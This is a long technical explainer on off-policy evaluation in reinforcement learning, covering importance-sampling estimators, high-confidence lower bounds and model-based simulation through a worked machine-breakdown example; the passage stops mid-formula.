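# Off-policy evaluation with learned models: estimating a new policy's performance from logged data, and how high-confidence bounds fail

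## Judging a policy from records made under another policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform, using only records made while a different policy was in control. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. A robot arm's controller follows a policy, and so, less explicitly, do the doctors on a hospital ward when they decide which patients get which drug.

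The problem usually arises as Thomas (2015) describes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A policy chosen by an expert has been running for some time. An engineer feeds the accumulated records to a learning algorithm, which produces a new policy, and somebody has to decide whether to switch. The simplest test would be to run the new policy for a while. But learning algorithms have a reputation for needing careful tuning and some luck, and Thomas observes that where a bad policy could be costly or dangerous, people often do not deploy the new one at all.

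The harm a poor policy can do depends on the setting. On a manufacturing robot it may only waste time, but at worst it damages the robot or injures people nearby, as Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) note in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation with Models*. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, list automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol and control of neural prostheses among the applications that such worries hold back. Their own test case was online advertising, where a mistake costs money. For medicine, Steier (2025) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, with quantified confidence, that it improves on current practice.

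### A machine with two speeds

A hypothetical machine works a shift of ten steps. At each step an operator runs it either fast, for a reward of 1, or slow, for a reward of 0.7. The machine can break only on a fast step that directly follows another fast step, with probability 0.1 on each such step. A break ends the shift, but the reward for that step still counts.

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (what there is to know about the situation at a given step), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. It also has a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The machine's state therefore has to include the speed of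 the previous step, the step number, and whether the machine still works. A state that recorded only "running" would leave out the previous step's speed, which is what makes a fast step risky.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode, here one shift, produces a trajectory $H$: the states, actions and rewards in order. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average:

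$$g(H) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(S_t, A_t), \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi}\,[\,g(H)\,].$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the machine, $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, so all rewards count equally, and the steps after a breakdown have zero reward. A shift that goes fast, slow, fast, fast and then ends in a breakdown has a return of 3.7.

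Off-policy evaluation involves two policies. The behaviour policy was in control when the records were made. For the machine, it chooses fast or slow with probability 1/2 each, whatever the state. The evaluation policy is the new one, whose value we want to know without running it. For the machine, it is "always fast".

Anyone who knows the rules can compute both values exactly. A policy's value is the sum, over the ten steps, of the probability that the machine is still running when the step begins times the average reward of that step. Under the always-fast policy the machine is certain to reach steps 1 and 2, and from then on each further step has a 0.9 chance of following the one before, so

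$$V(\text{always fast}) = 1 + \left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^8\right) = 1 + \frac{1 - 0.9^9}{0.1} \approx 7.13.$$

The coin-flip policy takes a little more bookkeeping, because the danger depends on the previous step. Let $f_t$ be the probability that the machine is running at the start of step $t$ and has just had a fast step, and $s_t$ the probability that it is running and has not. Then $s_1 = 1$, $f_1 = 0$, and

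$$s_{t+1} = 0.5\,(s_t + f_t), \qquad f_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + 0.45\,f_t,$$

where 0.45 is the chance of choosing fast again (0.5) times the chance of getting away with it (0.9). Adding $s_t$ and $f_t$ gives the probability of reaching each step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | 7.13 |
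| Coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.841 | 0.820 | 9.17 |

The sums are the expected numbers of steps worked. The coin-flip policy receives an average reward of 0.85 per step, so its value is 0.85 × 9.17 ≈ 7.79. The new policy receives more reward per step than the coin-flip policy, but its value is about two thirds of a point lower per shift because it loses about two more steps to breakdowns.

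The evaluator knows none of this. She has a pile of records from coin-flip shifts and has to judge the always-fast policy from them.

### Why the recorded average answers the wrong question

She could average the returns in the records. With enough shifts, that average settles near 7.79, the value of the policy that made the records. More data makes the estimate of that value more precise, but she wants the value of a different policy. Thomas illustrates the problem with two histograms for a small grid-navigation task, one of returns under the behaviour policy and one of returns under the evaluation policy. The goal is to find the mean of the second from samples of the first.

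Forecasting from the rewards of single steps is no better, because it leaves out how a fast step affects later steps. In every record, fast steps have a reward of 1 and slow steps have a reward of 0.7, so this method predicts a total reward of 10 for ten fast steps.

A more careful evaluator might keep only the shifts in which the operator chose fast every time, since those look like shifts under the new policy. About 4.6% of coin-flip shifts qualify, and their average return is 2.87, far below the true 7.13. A shift that breaks down at step 2 needs only two coin flips to come up fast, while a shift that lasts all ten steps needs ten, so the filter lets through too many early breakdowns. More than half of the shifts that pass it ended at step 2. If she requires ten fast steps instead, about one shift in 2,400 qualifies, and all of these have a return of exactly 10, because this filter removes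 every shift that broke down before the last step.

The same records can give 2.87, 7.79 or 10, depending on which average the evaluator takes, and none of these is an estimate of 7.13. The evaluator needs the share of pairs of consecutive fast steps that ended in a breakdown, and the records contain plenty of such pairs to calculate it from.

### What a 95% lower bound means

Suppose she finds a sound way to use that information and arrives at 7.3. This is an estimate, a single number meant to be close to the true value, with no indication of how close. Off-policy estimates vary a lot between sets of records, and Thomas thinks users can reasonably distrust them when they come without a measure of accuracy. A lower confidence bound is a more cautious number, computed by a method that should put it at or below the true value in at least a stated share of cases, commonly 95%.

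Thomas's dissertation gives an example from digital marketing with 100,000 trajectories. The old policy's observed click rate was 0.00432. Thomas estimated the new policy's rate at 0.00484, with a 95% lower bound of 0.00447, and treated 0.004957 as the true rate. The estimate was closer to the true rate, but the bound was more useful for deciding whether to adopt the new policy, because even the bound was above the old policy's rate.

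It is easy to get wrong what the 95% refers to. In Thomas's account the behaviour policy, the evaluation policy and the confidence level are all fixed. So is the evaluation policy's true value, although nobody knows it. Only the trajectories are random. Since the bound is a function of the trajectories, the bound is random too, and the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_e) \ge \hat V_{\text{low}}(D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

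where $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy, $D$ is the data set and $\delta$ is the allowed error rate, 0.05 for a 95% bound. The repetitions are repetitions of the whole exercise. Imagine a thousand evaluators who each record their own 100 coin-flip shifts and each apply the same method. If the method is valid, one should expect no more than about 50 of them to report a number above 7.13.

Once an evaluator has computed a bound from her records, say 6.4, nothing random is left, and 6.4 either lies below the true value or does not. Thomas reports that people often misunderstood this when he presented the work. He gives the example of a researcher who computes a bound of 0.8 for an executive. The researcher can say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the new policy's performance, but not that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95.

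The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a method ignores the records and returns 0 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest. For the machine, this method fully satisfies the requirement, but it badly misleads anyone who receives the 10. The 95% describes the method over many data sets, so it gives no assurance about a single result. Whether to trust that result depends on what else one knows about how the method works.

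The bound also applies only to the average return across shifts, so a hospital that cares about its worst outcomes needs more than this bound. Always-fast shifts have an average return of 7.13, but about 41% of them return less than 7, and one in ten ends at step 2 with a return of 2.

### The high-confidence problem

Hanna and colleagues call the task the high confidence off-policy evaluation problem, a name they take from Thomas. In their statement of it, a method is given $n$ trajectories from a behaviour policy, an evaluation policy and an allowed error rate $\delta$, and must return a number that lies below the evaluation policy's true value with probability $1 - \delta$. This condition alone is easy to meet because all the machine's rewards are positive, so a method that always returns 0 is never wrong. The aim is therefore a bound that is as high as possible while still meeting the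 condition, which researchers call a tight bound.

The evaluator can use a tight lower bound on the new policy's value to decide whether to switch, by switching only if the bound exceeds the old policy's value. She can estimate the old policy's value, 7.79, by plain averaging, since the old policy made the records. The new policy's true value is 7.13, so she would switch only if the bound were too high, which happens in at most 5% of data sets with a valid 95% method. She learns little if the bound is below 7.79, because the new policy may be worse or she may have too few records. Thomas and colleagues also reverse the calculation, so that the user supplies the threshold, here 7.79, and the method returns the confidence that the new policy's value exceeds it.

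Theoretical work often uses a two-sided version of the requirement. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that a certain number of trajectories is enough for an estimate to fall within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, under assumptions about the environment and how well the records cover it. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from such an estimate yields a lower bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the seventh power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 128.

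Methods differ in whether they guarantee the "at least" in these statements. Thomas calls a method exact if it keeps the error rate at or below $\delta$ without any assumption beyond the basic description of the environment. He calls it approximate if it adds assumptions that may be false, for example that averages follow a bell curve, so that its error rate is only roughly $\delta$. People still use approximate methods because they need far fewer records to give a tight bound. With a few hundred trajectories, an exact bound can be so low that it rules out almost nothing.

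### Two routes from the records to a value

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017), presented at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), gives up a strict guarantee in exchange for approximate bounds from fewer trajectories. Hanna and colleagues objected that exact bounds built on reweighted records needed a great deal of data, and that existing methods using a model of the environment worked only with discrete states, which excludes most robots. To reduce the data needed, they combined learned models of how the environment responds to actions with the bootstrap, which gauges how much an estimate would vary by recomputing it on samples redrawn from the data.

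Behind this lie two basic ways of getting from the old policy's records to the new policy's value.

One method is to reweight the records, which statisticians call importance sampling. It weights each recorded return by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The always-fast policy always chooses fast twice in a row, while the coin-flip policy does so a quarter of the time, so a shift that broke down after two fast steps gets a weight of 4. A shift with ten fast steps gets a weight of 1,024, and any shift with a slow step gets 0. These weights correct the fault in the evaluator's filters, which counted two-step and ten-step shifts equally, but they also make the estimate depend on a few shifts with very large weights.

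The other approach is to simulate. The evaluator uses the records to estimate how the machine behaves, especially how often a fast step after a fast step breaks it, and then runs the always-fast policy in that learned model. Every recorded pair of consecutive fast steps helps, including pairs from shifts that were slow most of the time. Hanna and colleagues note that simulation may be the only option when nobody knows the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, as with medical records where the doctors' rule for choosing treatments is unknown. But the estimate is only as good as the model, and if the model has the wrong form (for example, if it ignores the previous step), more records will not correct the error. One of Hanna and colleagues' two bootstrap methods relies on simulation alone, and the other uses a model to reduce the variance of the estimate from reweighted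 records.

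## Reweighting the records, and the exact bounds built on it

The weights of 4 and 1,024 in the machine example come from a short calculation, and the evaluator can do it without knowing how often the machine breaks. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a whole trajectory is

$$p_\pi(H) = d_0(S_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{L-1} P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution over starting states. Two of the three factors, $d_0$ and $P$, belong to the environment and are the same whichever policy is in control. When the evaluator divides the probability under the evaluation policy by the probability under the behaviour policy, they cancel:

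$$\rho_L = \frac{p_{\pi_e}(H)}{p_{\pi_b}(H)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_e(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid S_t)}.$$

This ratio is the importance weight. The new policy's value is an average over its own trajectories, and multiplying and dividing by $p_{\pi_b}(H)$ turns it into an average over the old policy's trajectories:

$$V(\pi_e) = \sum_H p_{\pi_e}(H)\, g(H) = \sum_H p_{\pi_b}(H)\, \frac{p_{\pi_e}(H)}{p_{\pi_b}(H)}\, g(H) = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi_b}\big[\rho_L\, g(H)\big].$$

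So a recorded return times its weight is, on average, exactly the value the evaluator wants. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

The division requires the old policy to sometimes take each action the new policy would take. Suppose the operators had always run the machine slow on step 3. Then the only shifts with a positive weight would be those in which the machine broke down on step 2, and the estimate would settle near 0.2 instead of 7.13. Thomas and colleagues prove that with non-negative returns, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate. A lower bound built on the estimate therefore stays valid, though it may be too low to be useful.

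Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, point out that the evaluator needs only the probabilities the old policy gave to the recorded actions, not the whole policy. She also does not need a correct description of the state, provided both policies act on information in the records. Even if she has never noticed that two fast steps in a row are dangerous, she still computes a weight of 1,024 for ten fast steps, and her estimate is still unbiased.

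### Four ways to use the weights

The plain average of weighted returns is ordinary importance sampling. Write $\rho_t^i$ for the weight of trajectory $i$ up to step $t$ (if the trajectory has already ended, the weight keeps its last value) and $r_t^i$ for its reward at step $t$. Then

$$\text{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_L^i\, g(H_i).$$

This formula multiplies the reward of step 1 by the ratios of all ten steps, although nothing that happens on step 7 can change what the machine earned on step 1. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced a form that weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step:

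$$\text{PDIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{t-1}\rho_t^i\, r_t^i.$$

This per-decision estimate is also unbiased. Given everything up to some step, the next ratio averages $\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\pi_e(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s) = 1$, so multiplying an early reward by later ratios adds noise without changing the mean. Half of the machine's coin-flip shifts contribute to the per-decision estimate, because half begin with a fast step, while only 4.6% contribute to the ordinary estimate.

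Both forms divide by $n$, the number of trajectories. The weighted forms divide by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_L^i\, g(H_i)}{\sum_i \rho_L^i}, \qquad \text{PDWIS} = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_t^i\, r_t^i}{\sum_i \rho_t^i}.$$

Weighted importance sampling takes a weighted average of the recorded returns, so its estimate always stays within their range, while an ordinary importance sampling estimate can fall outside it. For example, no shift can return more than 10, but a single shift of ten fast steps, with a weight of 1,024, adds 10.24 to the average over 1,000 records. Weighted importance sampling also includes that weight in the denominator, which, as Precup and colleagues explain, smooths out the jump.

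For the machine, the standard deviations can be worked out exactly for the first two forms and as large-sample approximations for the weighted ones:

| Estimator | Standard deviation per trajectory | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (IS) | 218 | 760,000 |
| Per-decision (PDIS) | 54 | 46,000 |
| Weighted (WIS) | 62 | 61,000 |
| Weighted per-decision (PDWIS) | 26 | 11,000 |

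A standard error of 0.25 is not a demanding target here, since the two policies' values differ by only 0.66.

The weighted forms are steadier but biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return. Hanna and colleagues note that the estimate's mean is then the old policy's value, and that the estimate moves towards the new policy's value as records accumulate. In small samples it is therefore biased towards the value of the policy that made the records. If the new policy is worse than the old one, this bias makes it look better than it is, which is the error a lower bound is supposed to prevent. Thomas advises users to ask, before using an approximate bound based on weighted estimates, whether a lower bound on the value of the better of the two policies would be acceptable.

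That description assumes that every record has a positive weight. The always-fast policy gives zero weight to any shift with a slow step, so a single record yields its own return if the shift was all fast, and zero divided by zero otherwise. The plain average return of the all-fast shifts is 2.87, so the weighted estimate for this policy starts there, well below the truth, and rises as records are added. Dividing by the total weight also removes the protection that Thomas and colleagues proved for missing actions, because it rescales the weights over whatever trajectories remain.

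Precup and colleagues compared these estimators on 100 randomly built decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. One behaviour policy chose each action half the time, and the other reversed the target's preference. Over up to 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling was slow and noisy, and the weighted form did much better. The per-decision form did fairly well in the long run with the even behaviour policy but was slow with the reversed one. The weighted per-decision form did poorly with both, which surprised them. The reason may be their printed formula, which divides by a single total taken over all steps. With a reward of 1 on each of ten steps, it gives 1 instead of 10. The version above, which Hanna and colleagues use, divides separately at each step and gives 10.

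Weighted importance sampling (WIS) has since become the usual choice where some bias is tolerable. Mahmood, van Hasselt and Sutton (2014), in *Weighted importance sampling for off-policy learning with linear function approximation*, call it the most effective variant of importance sampling. They also show that the WIS estimate is the value of $v$ that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum_i \rho_L^i\,(g(H_i) - v)^2$.

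### Why long episodes are hard

A weight is a product with one factor per step, and its spread grows like a product too. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean of the squared weight is multiplied at each step by

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},$$

which equals 1 when the two policies agree and exceeds 1 otherwise. For always fast against a coin flip it is 2. Ignoring breakdowns, the mean squared weight is then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

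When the policies differ much less, the same problem appears over longer horizons. If the new policy chooses fast with probability 0.6 where the old one used 0.5, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 1.5 after ten steps, 50 after a hundred and $10^{17}$ after a thousand. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Per-decision and weighted forms reduce the variance, but Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, still count the horizon as a key problem for all estimators built on products of weights.

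Among ordinary cases, reweighting works worst when the new policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state. Each step multiplies a record's weight by zero if the recorded action differs from the new policy's choice, and otherwise by one over the old policy's probability of that action. If that probability is one in ten at every step, a record with ten matching steps gets a weight of ten billion. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, a recorded action almost never matches exactly, so almost every record gets a weight of zero unless the evaluator adds some randomness to the new policy.

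### Hoeffding's inequality and the largest possible weight

To turn an estimate into an exact lower bound, the evaluator needs a limit on how far the average of $n$ independent numbers can stray above its mean. The simplest such limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent, lie between 0 and $b$ and have mean $\mu$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

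Here each $X_i$ is a weighted return. The inequality doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample, only the upper limit $b$, but $b$ can be very large. For the machine, the largest weighted return is $10 \times 1{,}024 = 10{,}240$. With 1,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the inequality subtracts about 396 from an estimate near 7. The evaluator can conclude only that the new policy's value is probably above −389, which doesn't help because she already knew it could not be below 0. She would need about 157 million shifts to reduce the subtraction to 1. Per-decision weights lower the largest possible value to 2,046 and the number of shifts needed to about 6.3 million.

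Hoeffding's inequality treats the data as though values near $b$ might be common. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil uses the sample variance $s^2$ as well:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range $b$ is now divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, so its influence shrinks faster as $n$ grows. The last term, which contains $b$, is still needed because the sample may include none of the rare heavy weights, and $s^2$ is then far too small. If the sample variance equals the true variance, a margin of 1 for the machine requires about 510,000 trajectories, or about 50,000 with per-decision weights.

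In one-step problems, the range is often small enough for this inequality to be practical. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses it to decide when a search engine may switch to a newly learned policy for ranking documents. There, $b$ is the largest reward divided by the smallest probability with which the old system showed a ranking. If that probability is 1 in 100 and a click counts as 1, $b$ is 100. The system switches only when the lower bound for the new policy reaches the upper bound for the current one. At any one round, it therefore avoids switching to a worse policy with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$.

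### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues removed $b$ from the bound altogether. They start from the fact that replacing large values by smaller ones can only lower a mean. So choose a threshold $c$, replace each weighted return $X_i$ by $Y_i = \min\{X_i, c\}$, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the $Y_i$, which cannot exceed $c$:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

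A lower bound on the mean of the truncated values is also a lower bound on the true mean. The general version allows a different threshold for each trajectory, which is useful when several old policies produced the records and their weights have different ranges.

Lowering the threshold $c$ discards more value, but setting it high brings back the large subtraction. The evaluator must also choose $c$ without looking at the data used for the bound, or the inequality no longer applies. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, use them to predict which $c$ will give the highest bound, and compute the bound on the rest. They call this method ad hoc and suggest that a better one would adapt the number of trajectories set aside.

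Their first test used a shortened version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 and limited episodes to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was above a billion, yet the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. From these data they computed four 95% lower bounds:

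| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated | 0.154 |

Anderson's inequality uses the whole sorted sample and depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible. It requires all the records to come from one behaviour policy, and it tends to be looser when the tail is short.

The second test was closer to practice. Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. In each trajectory, a policy chose 20 times between two classes of advertisement and received a reward of 1 for each click. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the truncated bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for another million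 trajectories. The paper gives the bound for all 6 million as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

So it took 2 million trajectories to certify a gain of about 12%. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect them within days or weeks, but a hospital or a robotics laboratory cannot. In Thomas's dissertation, 100,000 trajectories were enough for a bound above the old click rate, because the gap between the policies was somewhat wider and the dissertation used a per-decision form of the weights.

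How much truncation helps depends on how much of the policy's value is in the tail. In mountain car the best threshold was around 100, and truncating there did little harm, since the bound stayed close to the sample average. Truncation does more harm in the machine example, where 4.30 of the always-fast policy's 7.13 points come from shifts with a weight of 1,024. With sample averages at their expected values and the best threshold, ordinary weights give a bound of about 0.2 from 1,000 trajectories and 1.1 from 10,000. At 100,000 it is better not to truncate, and the bound is about 4.4. All three bounds are above zero, but the first two are almost uninformative.

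Exact bounds can also be far more conservative than their stated error rate requires. Thomas tested the truncated and Anderson inequalities on samples of 5 to 2,000 numbers from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. In a million trials, the 95% lower bounds never exceeded the true mean. Approximate methods, including the bootstrap, try to produce tighter bounds by using more of the allowed 5% error rate.

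### Self-normalised and betting bounds

Another way to avoid a bound that depends on the largest weight is to build it on the weighted estimator, which stays within the range of the returns however large the weights are. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) does this for one-step problems. Its bound starts from the weighted estimate and subtracts a margin that depends on how unevenly the weight is spread over the records. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that corrects the small-sample bias, and subtracts a small term to account for chance in which situations were recorded. When the two policies coincide, the factor is 1. The evaluator computes the margin and the factor by repeatedly redrawing actions from the old policy in the recorded situations, so she has to know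 that policy's probabilities there for every action, not just the recorded one. The proof also assumes that in each situation exactly one action has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, which is true of classification tasks but not of the machine.

Kuzborskij and colleagues relate their margin to a quantity that is useful well beyond one-step problems, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho^i\right)^2}{\sum_i (\rho^i)^2}.$$

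The effective sample size is roughly the number of records from the new policy itself that would give an equally good estimate. If all weights are equal, it is $n$. For the machine, putting the expected sums into the formula gives about 2 for 1,000 coin-flip shifts.

Betting gives an exact bound for longer episodes too. Imagine a sceptic who wants to refute the claim that the new policy's value is $m$. She starts with 1 unit of money and goes through the weighted returns in order. Before each one she picks a stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and $1/m$, using only the records she has already seen, and after $n$ records she has

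$$W_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(X_i - m)\big).$$

If $m$ is the true value, each factor averages 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to gain, and the chance that her money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator therefore discards every $m$ against which the money reaches 20, and the smallest remaining $m$ is a 95% lower bound. Since no $X_i$ is negative and no stake exceeds $1/m$, the money cannot fall below zero, and the calculation needs no upper limit $b$. The evaluator may also check the bound after each new trajectory and stop when she likes, which would invalidate a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. But the sceptic can win money only on heavy shifts that are in the records.

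### When nobody knows the old policy

All the bounds so far require the old policy's action probabilities, which medical records, for example, do not contain. The evaluator can estimate these probabilities from the records, but the bounds then lose their exact guarantee, and the estimation errors multiply along the trajectory. If each estimated probability is 5% too low, the weight for a ten-step trajectory is 67% too high.

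Precup and colleagues proposed tree backup for this case. It keeps running estimates of the value of every action, including those the old policy did not take, and at each recorded step averages them using the new policy's probabilities. The formula does not use the old policy, which may even change over time as long as it never stops trying any action in any state. In their comparison, tree backup was the most accurate method in the medium and long run. However, it relies on a correct state description, and their proofs cover only problems small enough for a table with one entry per state and action.

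A larger family of methods replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio that compares how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there. If the new policy visits a pair $(s, a)$ three times as often as the pair appears in the records, each recorded reward at that pair gets a weight of 3. For the machine, the weight in an unbroken run of fast steps would be 2 on step 1 and 4 on step 2, then fall slowly to about 2.15 on step 10, where the product of ratios reaches 1,024. After step 1, a fast step that follows a slow one gets a weight of zero.

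The evaluator cannot compute these visitation ratios from the two policies alone, because they also depend on how often the machine breaks. She has to estimate them from recorded transitions, which requires defining the state correctly. If she leaves out the previous speed, her estimate of the bad policy's value settles near 8.4 instead of 7.13, and that policy appears to beat the old one.

The estimation uses a balance condition. With discounting, the share of time that the new policy spends at a pair, $d(s, a)$, must equal $1-\gamma$ times the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow arriving from other pairs. Earlier methods look for ratios that satisfy this balance when tested against a chosen set of functions, called critics. Their guarantees require a set of critics rich enough to detect every relevant imbalance, which is hard to check. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation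 without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use critics. It starts from a guess at the ratios, pushes it one step forward through the recorded transitions, fits a new ratio function to the result, and repeats. In the ideal case of unlimited data, each round shrinks the distance to the true ratios by at least the factor $\gamma$, so fifty rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ leave at most about half a percent of the initial error.

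In exchange, the family of functions used to fit the ratios has to contain the true ratio or something close to it, and the records have to include every state-action pair the new policy would reach. If any are missing, van der Laan and Kallus count the new policy's rewards only up to the first missing pair. With non-negative rewards, that gives a value below the true one, much as missing actions do in ordinary importance sampling. This lower value still has to be estimated, and sampling error can make the estimate too high.

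An evaluator can compute actual intervals from value functions. The function $Q(s, a)$ gives the total reward the new policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $Q(s, a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $Q$ at the next step. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) tests candidate functions against this equation on the recorded transitions. A candidate that assigns 10 points to always running fast implies that the machine never breaks, but it does break in about one in ten recorded pairs of fast steps. For the true $Q$, the mismatches average zero, and a concentration inequality limits how large their combined size can be by chance. The evaluator keeps all candidates within that limit and reports the lowest and highest values among them as the ends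 of the interval.

This needs no action probabilities or products of weights, but the true $Q$ must lie in the set of candidates. A small set gives a short interval that may be wrong, a very large one gives an interval too wide to use, and the records alone cannot determine how large the set should be. In 2021, Feng, Tang and colleagues tightened the intervals by about an order of magnitude and dropped the requirement that the recorded transitions be independent, so each transition, rather than each trajectory, counts as a data point. Without independence, a valid interval may not be short enough to use. If the records repeat one transition a million times, the interval can still be correct, but it will not shrink.

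## Simulating the new policy in a learned model

The evaluator can also simulate the new policy $\pi_e$ instead of weighting the coin-flip records. From the records she estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, the distribution of starting states $\hat d_0$, and the rewards if she doesn't already know them. She draws a starting state from $\hat d_0$, lets the new policy choose an action, draws the next state from $\hat P$, and repeats the last two steps until the episode ends. Her estimate $\hat V(\pi_e)$ is the average return over many simulated episodes.

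When states and actions are few enough for a table, fitting means counting:

$$\hat P_t(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n_t(s, a, s')}{n_t(s, a)},$$

where $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of times the records show action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and $n_t(s,a,s')$ is how many of those visits led to $s'$. With a table she doesn't need random simulation. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, start from the estimated distribution of starting states, push it forward one step at a time using $\hat P$ and the new policy, and add up the expected rewards. This is the bookkeeping that gave 7.13 for the always-fast policy, with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

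For the machine, she has to estimate only one number, the break rate on a fast step that follows a fast step. A coin-flip shift contains about two such steps on average, so 1,000 shifts give her about 2,000 trials of an event with probability 0.1. Her estimate of the always-fast policy's value then has a standard error of about 0.15. For a standard error of 0.25, she needs about 370 shifts, or about 530 if she estimates a separate break rate for each step. The best of the four reweighting estimators needed 11,000 shifts to reach the same standard error.

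The model needs fewer records because it also learns from shifts to which reweighting would give zero weight. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explains the difference by data coverage. Importance sampling needs the product of action ratios to stay small along the whole trajectory, while a model fitted by maximum likelihood only needs the new policy not to visit any state-action pair much more often than that pair appears in the records. For the machine, the product reaches 1,024, while the largest ratio of visits is 4.

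The old policy's action probabilities appear nowhere in this calculation. If the state is complete, the chance of a breakdown after a given action doesn't depend on who chose the action or why. Madhow and colleagues rely on this to handle records made by a policy that changed in response to earlier records, as a doctor's prescribing does. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that shrinks faster, their bound on the estimation error is

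$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a} d_t^{\pi_e}(s,a)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}^{\pi_e}(s')\big]}{n_t(s,a)}},$$

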